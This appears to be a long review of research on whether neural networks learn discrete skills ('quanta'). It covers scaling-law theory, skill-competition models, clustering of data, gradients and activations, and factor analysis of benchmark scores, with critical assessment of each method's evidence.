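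A power law does not show that quanta exist, since scaling laws can also be derived without assuming a list of separate skills. *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* (Gokhale, 2023) derives them by treating training as a walk from one complete algorithm to another.

### What a network learns next

In the original theory, the order in which a network learns quanta depends only on how often each is used, and learning one quantum has no effect on the next. Michaud and colleagues themselves suggested that quanta might depend on one another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which Michaud co-authored, examines what happens when skills compete.

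Liu and colleagues trained a small network on two unrelated parity tasks, one of which appeared ten times as often as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, not the ten times as long expected if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. The network made rapid progress on the rare task only after it had finished learning the common one. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect. They found that it can also occur when one task depends on another.

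One proposed explanation for the competition between unrelated tasks is the way optimizers turn gradients into parameter changes. Gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a rare task gets a small but steady share of every step. SignGD uses only the sign of each number in the gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. The common task has much larger gradients, so it determines nearly all the signs until the network has learned it. Its gradient then almost disappears, and the rare task determines the signs instead. In simulations with SignGD, the rare task took at most about twice as long to learn as the common one, however rare it was. Adam, a widely used optimizer, gave results between those of gradient descent and SignGD in the experiment with two parity tasks.

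Their *Resource model* describes this competition in a single equation. Each skill has a level between 0 and 1 and gets a share of the learning in proportion to its frequency multiplied by how much of it remains to be learned. If one skill accounts for 95 per cent of examples and another for 5 per cent, the common skill initially gets 95 per cent of the learning, ignoring a term for wasted effort. By the time the network has learned 99 per cent of the common skill, it has learned about a fifth of the rare one, which then gets about 80 per cent of the learning.

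If each skill took the same time to learn and started when the previous one finished, the number of learned skills would grow in proportion to training steps, and the predicted scaling exponent for steps would be α instead of α/(α + 1). In multitask sparse parity, the exponent would be 0.4, nearer to the measured 0.45. In the simulations, however, this strict sequence appeared only when skill frequencies fell steeply, and only for the first few skills. The others improved more smoothly.

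The Resource model also allows a network to have learned only part of a skill, since the rare skill in the example is one-fifth learned for part of the training. The model still has a list of separate skills and a typical order of learning, neither of which requires skills to be indivisible.

### Demand and complexity

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, September 2026) keeps the all-or-nothing quantum and gives a fuller account of the order. It defines a quantum relative to a particular network, as a computation that the network acquires in one coordinated change. The same computation could be a single quantum in one network and several in another.

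In their account, an ordinary training step moves the parameters in a direction averaged over all the examples. Examples that require the same missing computation push the parameters in similar directions, so their effects add up, while unrelated examples have no consistent effect. The push towards a quantum is therefore proportional to its *demand*, the probability that an example requires it.

How quickly a network learns a quantum depends on how far its parameters have to move and how far a typical example moves them in the right direction. The first distance divided by the second is the quantum's *conditional complexity*, so called because it depends on what the network has already learned. Minniti and colleagues give the example of computing the eighth power of a number. This may be hard to learn directly, but a network that can already square numbers only has to do so three times.

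Learning time is proportional to complexity divided by demand, so the *priority* of a quantum is its demand divided by its conditional complexity. Suppose 10 per cent of examples need quantum A, which has a complexity of 5, and 4 per cent need quantum B, which has a complexity of 1. Their priorities are 0.02 and 0.04, so the network learns B first, even though more examples need A. If having B reduces A's complexity to 1.5, A's priority rises to 0.067. Some quanta also have strict prerequisites, so at any moment the network learns the highest-priority quantum whose prerequisites it already has.

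*Hierarchical sparse parity* tests this by extending sparse parity so that some tasks build on others. Each task has its own parity to compute, and all but the simplest tasks combine that parity with the answer to a "parent" task using NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. The network receives only the bits, a label for the task and the right answer, so it has to learn the structure from examples.

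A version with no hierarchy used 64 tasks with different frequencies. The loss on each task dropped sharply, but the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop for a typical task. The network tended to learn more frequent tasks earlier. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, where −1 would mean that the network learned tasks exactly in order of frequency. The correlation was weaker, between −0.63 and −0.77, in repeats of the experiment that used new random starting points or gave the frequencies to different tasks. Frequency therefore affects the order of learning but does not fully determine it.

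Tasks with two components behaved differently. The best possible loss on a NAND is 0.81 bits without either input (the same quantity as before, with logarithms to base 2), 0.5 with one input and 0 with both. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 32 tasks, each combining a component of its own with one it shared with other tasks. On one task they examined closely, the network learned the task's own component by step 750, and the loss stayed near 0.5 for thousands of steps. The measure of the shared component passed the 80 per cent threshold at step 12,550. However, the network had already answered every example of the task correctly at step 11,400, so even here, when the network counts as having learned the skill depends on the criterion used. The researchers add that this is a single run, and that drops in loss of the expected size do not prove that the network divides the task as they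 did.

Changing how often tasks appeared in the data also changed the order of learning. In a two-level hierarchy, the researchers varied how often the network saw "child" tasks compared with the parent tasks they build on. When it saw children 1.1 times as often, it learned the parent first in all 96 cases. At twice as often, it learned the child first in 7 cases, and at five times as often, in 73. The tasks and the correct answers were the same throughout. So even when one skill builds on another in a textbook, a network does not have to learn them in that order. If the more advanced skill is common enough, the network may learn it directly.

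A hierarchy can also explain the power law in use frequencies, which Michaud and colleagues had assumed. Minniti and colleagues suppose that a few widely used quanta, such as recognizing a noun phrase, are at the bottom, and that the specialized skills above them are more numerous but each used less often. If each level has twice as many quanta as the one below, and each quantum is used 2.3 times less often, the frequencies follow a power law with α of about 0.2. In general, α depends on how fast use falls relative to how fast the number of quanta grows.

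When the researchers built hierarchies with α at 0.20, 0.25 and 0.34, the measured exponents for parameters were 0.20, 0.26 and 0.32. The results for data were less convincing. For α = 0.34, the measured exponent was 0.29 against a predicted 0.25, but it was 0.43 in the earlier half of the fitted range and 0.12 in the later half. The exponent also fell in the later half for the other two values of α. The researchers acknowledge that the fit depends on the range they chose.

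### Recovering quanta from a small network

Minniti and colleagues also tried to recover quanta from a network whose quanta they had not set in advance. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in current language models, to turn numerals into English words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". It had three layers and was trained on 300 numbers of up to six digits. The task is suitable because people understand its rules well.

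At many points in training, the researchers calculated how much each step helped the network predict each word. They then looked for groups of predictions that improved at the same times. Every prediction was either in a group or not, and a group counted as a candidate quantum only if it explained at least 3 per cent of the pattern in its layer. This gave 13 candidates. A threshold of 1 per cent gave 22, so how finely the skills were divided depended on the researchers' threshold as well as on the network.

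From the 13 candidates they built a second model, in which each quantum switches on for some inputs and passes its result to other quanta. It had about a third as many parameters as the transformer. Both models were tested on 300 numbers that neither had trained on. Given the correct words so far, the second model chose the same next word as the transformer 84.7 per cent of the time. The transformer chose the correct word 93.1 per cent of the time, and the second model 86.3 per cent.

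The difference was larger when the models had to produce whole names without help. The transformer got 70.3 per cent of the names right and the second model 45.7 per cent, partly because one wrong word makes the whole name wrong. The 84.7 per cent figure thus shows that the second model approximates the network well one word at a time, but not that it can replace the network.

The on-off description also loses information. In the three layers, the groups explained between 45 and 53 per cent of the pattern of improvement. A method with the same number of components that didn't require each prediction to be either in a group or out of it explained between 75 and 79 per cent. Much of what the network learned seems to be a matter of degree, at least when measured this way.

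Some of the recovered quanta are easy to interpret. One was active mostly when the group of digits being read included hundreds. Others are harder to recognize as skills. For one of these, the best description the researchers found was that the next word is a unit, such as "six", or that the number has five digits. They scored each description from 0 to 1 on how well it matched when the quantum was active, and only 6 of the 13 scored 0.7 or more. Five quanta were active when the transformer produced "forty" in 346, so the prediction of this word was polygenic.

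Quanta that appeared later in training tended to be in lower demand and to have a lower ratio of demand to complexity, as the theory predicts. The evidence is fairly weak because it comes from a single training run and because the researchers estimated complexity indirectly, from how widely the learning of a quantum was spread across the network.

None of the recovered quanta dealt well with zeros inside a number, such as those in 3002, and the transformer made its worst errors on such numbers. The researchers wrote a program for naming numbers, divided it into 20 steps and treated these as the quanta of an ideal solution. They trained a network with this structure and used its internal results as additional training targets for an ordinary transformer. The transformer's share of entirely correct names rose from 84.9 to 94.7 per cent, and from 61.7 to 89.0 per cent for numbers with zeros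 inside them. A human-written list of skills can evidently help a network to learn, even if the network would have divided the problem differently.

Minniti and colleagues have not tested their framework on natural language or on large models. Number naming follows a short, known procedure, unlike most of what people write. They do not know whether the same quanta would appear in repeated runs, or whether changing a quantum in the second model has the same effect as changing the corresponding mechanism in the transformer. They are also unsure how far sudden acquisition applies to complex skills, which might develop gradually or combine many routines that the network has only partly learned.

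### What could count against the hypothesis

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues called the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete probably their riskiest. They accepted that a smooth process might explain gradual improvement more simply than a large number of hidden quanta. In a January 2026 essay, Michaud put forward a "weak" form of the hypothesis and admitted that he knew of no clean experiment that would refute the idea.

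The hypothesis that networks learn skills as indivisible units, or quanta, is hard to test because it can fit opposite results. If an ability appears suddenly, it may depend on a single quantum, and if it improves gradually, it may depend on many. If a network learns a rare skill before a common one, the common skill may have had a higher conditional complexity. Each explanation may be right, but nobody can check it without a way to identify the quanta and measure their complexity independently of the learning curve.

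The loss curve would look almost the same if the network learned each quantum gradually, so it cannot show whether networks learn quanta all at once. Suppose that a network has fully learned the quanta up to *n*/2, half learned those between *n*/2 and 2*n*, and learned none beyond that. At α = 0.083, its excess loss is only about 0.2 per cent higher than that of a network that has learned exactly the first *n* quanta. This percentage is the same for every *n*, so the exponent does not change. The scaling law could therefore hold even if networks did not learn quanta all at once.

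Michaud's essay similarly shows that a network that permanently skips every *M*-th quantum has the same exponent as one that learns them all. Suppose *M* = 10 and α = 0.083, so that the network skips quanta 10, 20, 30 and so on. The skipped quanta account for 10^−1.083, or about 8.3 per cent, of all predictions. The loss on these never improves, so the loss floor rises by 8.3 per cent of the difference between *b* and *a*. The remaining excess loss comes from the quanta beyond *n* that the network will eventually learn. It is about nine-tenths of what it would otherwise have been, and still falls as *n*^−α.

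Researchers usually estimate the floor from the same curve, so the higher floor would not seem unusual to them. They would see a normal scaling law with the expected exponent, and could not tell from it that the network had failed to learn a tenth of its skills, or whether carrying the 2 in 3 × 17 was one of the missing ones.

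## Skills found by grouping data, gradients and activations

A smooth average can hide which skills a network has learned, so several research teams have grouped individual examples by how a model handles them. Minniti and colleagues did this on a small scale with the words in number names, and others have done it with ordinary text and mathematics.

One reason to identify skills this way is that categories people find natural may have little to do with how models learn. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) tried such categories first in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*. They sorted about 41,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers, into 38 types, mostly by the verb in the instruction, such as "list", "edit" or "calculate". They then trained one model on equal amounts of each type and another on a random sample.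 The first model's average loss per type was only 0.007 lower, so sorting the examples this way barely helped in choosing training data.

Grouping can also turn up skills that few people would think to name, such as writing the hyphen in "fifty-one".

People still have to choose what to record about each example, what makes two examples similar and how many groups to form. These choices determine what counts as a skill, as definitions do in a written list, but they are harder to notice.

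### Slices of data

Chen and colleagues define a skill as a unit of behaviour with an associated slice of data. Training a model on part of that data must lower its loss, on average, on the rest. For example, if training on 800 sums about prices lowers a model's loss on 200 others, then doing sums about prices is a skill for that model.

The definition is meant to be flexible, so that a skill could be as narrow as writing questions in Spanish about certain Wikipedia articles or as broad as predicting the text of tax rulings. But it also covers slices of data that nobody would call a skill. A random tenth of a training set would usually qualify, because training on some of it helps with the rest. The definition also doesn't determine how broad a skill should be. If price sums about pens qualify and price sums about eggs qualify, the two together probably do too. Taken literally, the definition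 also excludes price sums as a skill for a model that already predicts them perfectly, because that model cannot improve.

To exclude arbitrary slices, Chen and colleagues look at how the slices in a set affect each other. They draw a link from skill A to skill B if a model trained on an equal mixture of the two reaches a chosen loss on B with no more data in total than a model trained only on B. Suppose a model trained only on Spanish question-writing needs 1,000 examples to reach that loss. If 900 examples are enough when half of them are English question-writing, there is a link from the English skill to the Spanish one. If the mixture takes 1,200, there is no link, even though only 600 of them are Spanish.

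A set of skills is *ordered* if some, but not all, of the possible links between them exist. Dividing data at random produces nearly every link, since each part helps with all the others, while dividing it into unrelated subjects produces hardly any. Neither division gives an order of learning to exploit.

Testing every pair of skills is slow, so for large collections they trained a model briefly on one category and drew a link to any other category on which its loss fell. The Alpaca verbs had 97.4 per cent of the possible links, compared with 42.7 per cent for a collection of language tasks called Natural Instructions, divided by type of task, and 3.9 per cent for a collection of legal texts, divided into its 31 sources. This shortcut is easier to satisfy than the definition because it doesn't check whether the model would have learned more from spending the same time on the second category.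 The Alpaca figure would therefore probably be lower under the full definition, but the tiny gain from sampling Alpaca by verb supports the same conclusion.

The links between skills do not always match how a person would solve a problem. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and treated each digit of the answer as a skill. The model learned the ones digit in 32 per cent fewer training steps when it was also trained on the tens digit, even though the ones digit can be worked out without the tens.

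A logic puzzle called LEGO gave a similar result. Each puzzle has five variables in a chain. The first is 0 or 1, and each of the others is either the same as the one before it or the opposite. Skill 4 is finding the value of the fourth variable, which requires knowing the third. But training on skills 3 and 4 together gave about the same loss on skill 4 as training on skill 4 alone, while training on skills 2 and 4 together gave a lower loss.

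The researchers also used LEGO to test whether grouping could recover skills they had identified in advance. They took 500 puzzles, 100 for each of five skills, and represented each puzzle as a list of numbers. The standard k-means algorithm then sorted the lists into five groups by placing five centres and assigning each list to the nearest one. Random grouping would put about 20 per cent of the puzzles in the right group, or roughly 24 per cent if the researchers matched groups to skills in the way that gave the highest score.

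Grouping the puzzles by general-purpose representations of their text put between 23.9 and 25.2 per cent of them in the right group, about what chance would produce. Representations from a model trained on the puzzles did better, at 38.4 per cent. The best method used the history of the loss instead of the text and reached 61.0 per cent. Chen and colleagues trained a model ten times, each time on a different random mixture of the skills, and recorded its loss on every puzzle at 120 points in each run. They then grouped puzzles whose losses rose and fell together across the 1,200 measurements.

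So, at least for these puzzles, how a model learns an example is a better guide to the skill involved than the example's wording. But the method still misplaced about 195 of the 500 puzzles, even though the task was artificial, each skill had the same number of puzzles, and the researchers had set the number of groups to five. For ordinary text, nobody knows the right number of groups.

Chen and colleagues chose training data using existing categories and the links between them, rather than recovered groups. For example, mixing in a related task reduced a model's loss on stance detection (judging whether a text supports or opposes a claim) by 13.6 per cent compared with training on that task alone. This is evidence that links between human-named tasks are worth measuring, but it doesn't test the grouping method.

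### Similar gradients

Michaud and colleagues looked for skills in a trained model without following its training. Their method, *Quanta Discovery from Gradients*, groups tokens by their gradients. They reasoned that if a network uses the same internal mechanism to predict two tokens, adjusting that mechanism should affect both predictions, so the two gradients should be similar. If the network uses different mechanisms, the gradients should mostly involve different parameters.

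They applied the method to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to numbers and back. They selected 10,000 tokens from a large collection of text, all of which the model had given a probability of at least about 90 per cent. They chose well-predicted tokens because the model may have no mechanism for predicting the tokens it predicts badly, and because they expected well-predicted tokens to be more likely to depend on a single quantum. They left out tokens that the model could predict by copying a phrase from earlier in the text, because these were very common and the method had trouble grouping them.

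The next step is to scale every gradient to the same length, so that only its direction matters, and to measure the angle between each pair. Similarity is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for gradients at right angles and 0 for opposite ones. For example, the two-dimensional gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) are about 16 degrees apart, so their similarity is 0.91. Real gradients have millions of numbers each, and 10,000 tokens make about 50 million pairs.

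Spectral clustering, a standard technique, then treats the tokens as a network in which similar tokens are strongly connected, and divides the network where connections are weak. The researcher has to choose the number of groups. Michaud and colleagues' published examples come from a run with 400 groups, averaging 25 tokens each.

Many, but not all, of the groups made sense. Most consisted of predictions of the same token, and when Michaud and colleagues read through them, they usually found a shared reason for the prediction too. Some groups were more abstract. In one, the model was continuing a numerical sequence, so the predicted tokens were different numbers. When the researchers applied the method to a model trained on simple children's stories, one group contained the word "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained the commas after phrases such as "a few moments later". These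 examples are persuasive, but the researchers judged the groups by reading them and had no known correct grouping to compare them with, so they couldn't tell how many were wrong.

The method covers only tokens that the model already predicts confidently, so it cannot find skills that the model lacks or has half learned. Michaud and colleagues also found that tokens with almost no loss are by far the most common but contribute very little to the average loss, which comes mostly from tokens that the model predicts badly.

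The method also puts each token in exactly one group, as if every prediction depended on a single skill. The word "fifty" in the pens question, for example, could go into only one group. Michaud and colleagues call the single-skill assumption "likely unrealistic". When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes, which suggests that most predictions are polygenic, meaning that they depend on several skills.

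Michaud and colleagues hoped to test their theory using the sizes of the groups. If each group is a quantum, the largest groups should be the most frequently used quanta, and size should fall with rank as a power law. The loss of the Pythia models implied a slope of −1.08, which would make the 1,000th group about a twelfth the size of the 100th. The measured slope was −1.24, which would make it about a seventeenth the size of the 100th.

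The result depended on the number of groups, and they could not know the right number. So they ran the clustering with many different numbers, plotted the results together and measured the slope along their upper edge. They tested this on artificial gradients with known frequencies, and the estimated slopes were off by about 0.2. They also applied the whole method to multitask sparse parity, where they had set the slope to −1.4, and measured about −1.1.

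They describe the result for language as within the margin of error, which they estimate to be at least 0.2. This is true, but a margin that wide means the measurement barely tests the theory. A slope between −1.04 and −1.44 corresponds to an α between 0.04 and 0.44, which includes both the Pythia exponent of 0.083 and the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34. The parity result is also a problem for the theory, because the method gave too shallow a slope there. If it has the same bias on language, the true slope is steeper than −1.24 and further from the prediction.

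### Changes in loss along separate directions

A method that allows for polygenic predictions must let one token belong to several groups. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) does this with Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), which divides up the change in each token's loss.

Training moves all the parameters at once, but this movement can be split into movements along separate directions, just as a walk north-east is partly north and partly east. POLCA estimates how much the movement along each direction changes a token's loss. It multiplies the distance moved by the slope of the loss in that direction, then adds a small correction for curvature. Suppose the parameters move 0.01 along each of two directions, where the slopes of a token's loss are −3 and 2. Ignoring the correction, the first movement lowers the loss by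 0.03 and the second raises it by 0.02. The plain loss curve shows only the net fall of 0.01.

Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the loss surface curved most sharply at various points in training, making each new direction perpendicular to the earlier ones. They discarded directions along which the average loss rose over all of training, treating them as oscillation. For each remaining direction, they added up each token's changes in loss over time and grouped tokens with similar curves. A token can therefore belong to different groups along different directions.

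Their clustering method, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups of similar curves and leaves outliers ungrouped. It does not require the number of groups in advance, but it does require a minimum group size, which affects how fine the groups can be. In their arithmetic test, the minimum was 150 of 5,000 tokens, so a skill used by fewer than 3 per cent of the tokens could not form its own group.

For that test they trained a small transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. They already knew two kinds of skill to look for: which digit of the answer the model is predicting, and whether that digit includes a carry. Grouping tokens by their plain loss curves separated the digits well, because the model learned them at different speeds, but did not separate the carries. For each method, the table shows the purest group of carries, its purity (the share of its tokens that involved a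 carry) and its coverage (the share of all carry tokens that it contained, not counting stragglers). The last column gives the share of all groups whose curves bent most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

| What the researchers grouped | Purity | Coverage | Groups with a late bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss curves | 51% | 77% | 0% |
| Loss changes assigned to single parameters | 79% | 77% | 2% |
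| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 66% | 3% |
| POLCA with directions of high curvature | 97% | 74% | 36% |

The first row is no better than chance. If the digits being added are random, the tens digit of the answer includes a carry 45 per cent of the time and the hundreds digit 49.5 per cent. A group containing all the hundreds digits, unsorted by carry, would therefore be about 50 per cent pure. The 97 per cent is well above chance, but it is the best result among all the groups along up to 50 directions, and Kangaslahti and colleagues had adjusted the clustering settings to work well on this task.

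Fifty random directions also found a group that was 90 per cent carries, even though they would capture hardly any of the movement of a network with 9 million parameters. Much of the success in finding carries therefore comes from splitting up the loss, whatever the directions, so a pure group of carries is weak evidence that the network has a special direction for carrying.

High-curvature directions made a much bigger difference to the late bends, which Kangaslahti and colleagues call "hidden breakthroughs". Their formula picks out the point where a curve bends most, and every curve has such a point, however gentle the bend. The 36 per cent is therefore evidence that many groups changed while the average loss was flat, but not that they changed suddenly. Showing that requires looking at the curves themselves, some of which do drop steeply.

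POLCA's results support treating carrying either as one skill or as several. Along one direction, it found a group that was 90 per cent carries, including carries into the tens, hundreds and thousands. Along another, it found a group that contained carries into the thousands only. The network's parameters don't provide a reason to choose between these divisions.

Kangaslahti and colleagues then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia, where there are no known skills to compare the groups with. They followed 12,600 tokens along 26 directions, and checked whether the tokens in each group, or the three tokens before them, shared a part of speech. A group passed if one or two parts of speech accounted for 70 per cent of it at any of these positions. At least one group passed on 22 of the 26 directions. One of these groups consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause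 of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France", but rose for similar phrases in lists.

A direction passed if at least one of its groups matched at one position, so 22 of 26 directions passing does not mean that most groups were interpretable. Checking parts of speech can also find only grammatical patterns close to the token, and Kangaslahti and colleagues expect the directions they set aside to contain other skills. When they grouped the same tokens by plain loss, they found only one fairly simple skill, which was continuing a multi-token noun.

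The method is expensive because it requires frequent checkpoints and repeated measurements of curvature, so they have tried it only on small models.

### Directions in activations

Kang and colleagues work with activations, which are much easier to collect than training histories. Their method, AutoSkill, starts with 50,000 written solutions to mathematics problems. They run each solution through a model, record the activations at every layer and average them over the tokens, so that one long list of numbers represents each solution.

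They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the solutions differ most, then the perpendicular direction in which they differ next most, and so on. The top five to ten directions account for more than 90 per cent of the variation. Each direction has two ends, and Kang and colleagues treat each end as a skill. They keep ten directions for Llama3-8B, which gives 20 skills, and five for Qwen2.5-3B, which gives 10. GPT-5 names the skills after reading the solutions nearest each end.

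The strongest direction differed between the two models, but the second strongest in both ran from elementary calculation to abstract theory. Another direction in Llama ran from rigorous work on well-posed problems to "speculative, ad hoc reasoning", and Qwen had no clear counterpart.

To choose training data, Kang and colleagues ranked all 50,000 solutions along a direction and took the top or bottom half. Every solution falls in one of the two halves, so it belongs to exactly ten of Llama's 20 skills. These skills are very broad, closer to a style of mathematics than to a specific operation such as carrying a digit.

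Training a model fully on every half would take a lot of compute, so they first trained it on 1,000 solutions from each. On MATH-500, a set of varied mathematics problems, accuracy after this short training correlated at 0.73 with accuracy after full training across Llama's 20 skills. They could therefore use the short training to pick a promising skill.

The paper's largest gains were over random selection, up to 20 per cent on MATH-500 and 41 per cent on the harder AMC competition problems. Its gains over human-named skills were smaller. The table shows Qwen's accuracy after training on 10,000 solutions chosen at random or by AutoSkill, and after training on data from Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training, which uses a list of human-named skills to find a model's weak points.

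| Training data | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 50.0% | 86.0% | 20.0% |
| Human-named skills, existing solutions | 31.0% | 49.0% | 7.0% |
| Human-named skills, solutions by GPT-4o mini | 59.0% | 85.0% | 25.0% |
| AutoSkill | 60.8% | 84.5% | 28.0% |

AutoSkill was 1.75 points ahead of the better human-skill method on MATH-500, about nine problems out of 500, and three points ahead on AMC, but half a point behind on GSM8K. The methods also used solutions from different sources, and AutoSkill's were long ones written by strong reasoning models. With human-named skills, longer solutions raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 31 to 59 per cent. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of solutions may matter as much as the choice of skills.

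They also sorted the same 50,000 solutions into eight groups by the similarity of their text instead of by activations. No group beat a random sample of similar size by even one point on average. As in the LEGO experiment, grouping by how a model processes the text worked better than grouping by the text itself.

The same approach can measure how varied a set of examples is. Kang and colleagues collected 1,494 jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into answering harmful requests, from 32 papers that each described a different kind of attack. On a two-dimensional plot of a model's activations, prompts from different papers overlapped a great deal. The plot may exaggerate the overlap, because prompts that are close together on two directions can be far apart on others, and even 25 directions covered only 73 per cent of the variation. Training with prompts spread widely over the 25 directions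 still worked somewhat better than training with randomly chosen ones. In one test, the model refused 498 of 2,000 attacks after training with 100 widely spread prompts, compared with 461 after training with 100 random ones.

### Whether the groups are the model's own

Principal component analysis produces perpendicular directions for any model, so the method itself makes the directions found by Kang and colleagues perpendicular. They call these skills "model-native" and argue that, because the directions are perpendicular, no skill can duplicate another. If two skills corresponded to directions 53 degrees apart in a model's activations, and the solutions varied independently and equally along each, the analysis would return neither skill. Its first direction would lie halfway between the two and account for 80 per cent of the variation, and its second would be the contrast between them and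 account for the other 20 per cent. A direction with calculus at one end and graphs at the other could therefore be a contrast between two skills that are not opposites.

Perpendicular directions can also have nearly the same name. Qwen's list includes both "elementary numeric computation" and "elementary numeric calculations", and Llama's has "basic algebra, direct solutions" and "simple algebraic computations". These look much like the duplicates in GPT-4's list for GSM8K. The directions may differ in some way that the names don't reflect, but a reader can't tell from the list.

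POLCA's directions are perpendicular for the same reason. Kangaslahti and colleagues point out that each direction could mix several concepts, which directions at other angles might separate better. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis can miss structure in the activations, and suggest trying sparse autoencoders, which look for far more features, each narrower.

It is also unclear how far the activations reflect what a model can do. The solutions came from stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1, while Llama solved only 23 per cent of MATH-500 before the extra training. Its activations differ between the calculations and the proofs it reads, but this does not show that it can write either one.

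Kang and colleagues' main evidence is that the directions are useful for choosing training data. Other ways of sorting the data were useful too, including some that have nothing to do with a model's internal units. In the experiment where Llama trained on 25,000 solutions, the half chosen by AutoSkill raised average accuracy on the three tests by 4.4 points over random selection, and the half that another model rated most difficult raised it by 3.1 points. Difficulty ratings can help choose examples without corresponding to a unit inside Llama, so the usefulness of the directions is not enough to show that they are such units.

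The results for individual directions are even harder to explain in terms of skills. Of Llama's 20 halves, 19 gave better average accuracy than a random half, though eight did so by less than a point. So for nine of the ten directions, solutions from either end worked better than a mixture. Uniform training data may help whatever the subject, or the random samples may have happened to be poor, and neither explanation requires the directions to be skills. GPT-5 had labelled Llama's best half "speculative, ad hoc reasoning", which nobody would set out to teach. In Qwen, both halves of the strongest direction were more than a point worse than random selection.

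Kang and colleagues tested whether data chosen along Qwen's own directions helps Qwen more than data chosen along Llama's. Qwen averaged 50.6 per cent after training on data chosen with its own directions and 50.8 per cent with Llama's, compared with 47.4 per cent with random data. They take this to mean that the two models share some patterns that human lists miss, which may well be right. The result also weakens the case for deriving a separate list from each model, at least for choosing data.

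Changing a unit inside the model and observing the effect is a more direct test than choosing data. Kang and colleagues came close to this when they added one of Llama's directions to its activations while it solved problems. The share of MATH-500 problems it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 71.0 to 75.8 per cent. Subtracting the direction also raised the share, to as much as 74.2 per cent, so the improvement did not depend much on which skill they encouraged.

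A sharper test would predict which answers should change. If a network uses a direction to carry digits, blocking that direction should make it get 38 + 47 wrong, because the ones digits add up to more than 9, but should not affect 31 + 42. Kangaslahti and colleagues' addition model would suit this test because each of its sums either involves a carry or does not.

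## Skills as dimensions of test scores

Outsiders cannot block a direction inside many leading models because they lack access to the activations, but they do have test scores. One line of research, which psychologists developed to study human intelligence, uses only these scores to describe a model by its level on a few continuous dimensions.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists can explain much of the variation with a few broad abilities, such as solving unfamiliar problems or understanding written language. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* that the same might be true of language models. If so, a handful of abilities would explain why a model fails at a task and help predict how it will do on tasks nobody has tried. We would not need a criterion for whether a model has a skill,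 because each model would have more or less of each ability.

### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis is the standard way to find such dimensions. Suppose that four models take four tests, with these made-up scores (in per cent):

| Model | Reading | Vocabulary | Sums | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| D | 40 | 60 | 30 | 20 |

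Models that read well also have good vocabulary scores, but reading is no guide to sums, since A and B read equally well and differ greatly at sums. Two numbers per model are enough to reproduce the table. Give each model a level for words, which is +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D, and a level for numbers, which is +1 for A and C and −1 for B and D. Then

reading = 60 + 20 × words

vocabulary = 70 + 10 × words

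sums = 60 + 30 × numbers

word problems = 50 + 10 × words + 20 × numbers

Model B, for example, gets 50 + 10 − 20 = 40 on word problems. The two dimensions are called *factors*, and the multipliers are the tests' *loadings* on them. Real scores never fit exactly, so each test has a remainder that the factors do not explain. Researchers report the share of the variation in scores that the factors account for, which is 100 per cent in this example.

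The same table also fits a different pair of factors. One is the model's overall level (+1 for A, 0 for B and C, −1 for D), and the other is its leaning towards words over numbers (+1 for B, 0 for A and D, −1 for C). The reading score is then 60 + 20 × level + 20 × leaning, and the sums score is 60 + 30 × level − 30 × leaning. These formulas reproduce every score in the table, so the scores cannot show whether the models have verbal and numerical abilities or a general ability and a bias. Researchers usually choose the version in which each test loads mainly on one factor, because it is easiest to interpret, and then name the factors by looking at the tests.

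### Three factors, then one

Burnell and colleagues used results for 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of tests. The models dated from 2020 to 2023 and included several versions of GPT-3. Scores on different tasks mostly rose together, with an average correlation of 0.56. Using a procedure that balances accuracy against simplicity, they identified three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next token) and reasoning. Together, these explained 82 per cent of the variation.

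The factor names fit some tasks better than others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the comprehension factor covers tasks that Burnell and colleagues had themselves labelled as domain knowledge, commonsense reasoning and deductive reasoning. The three-factor model also fit the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a common index where researchers usually want at least 0.95. Burnell and colleagues expected this with so few language models, and a second method better suited to small samples gave nearly the same factors.

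The reasoning factor has a further weakness in that it mostly separates two closely related models from the other 27. Two versions of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, and no other model scored above 1.04. These two account for about 78 per cent of the factor's variation, though it may well reflect an ability to reason.

Ilić and Gignac (2023) had a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. For the revised version, they downloaded results in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They removed near-copies, which cut the sample from 3,862 models to 591, and chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from the psychology of intelligence: reasoning, knowledge of particular subjects, reading and writing, and mathematics.

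A single general factor explained 66 per cent of the variation, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in studies of people, and the four abilities did not appear as separate factors. The knowledge and reading tests also shared a weaker factor of their own. Ilić and Gignac adopted this model after their planned one failed, and to make it fit they let three pairs of similar tests correlate beyond what the factors explained. The general pattern is still clear, because all 12 tests correlated positively, by 0.73 on average.

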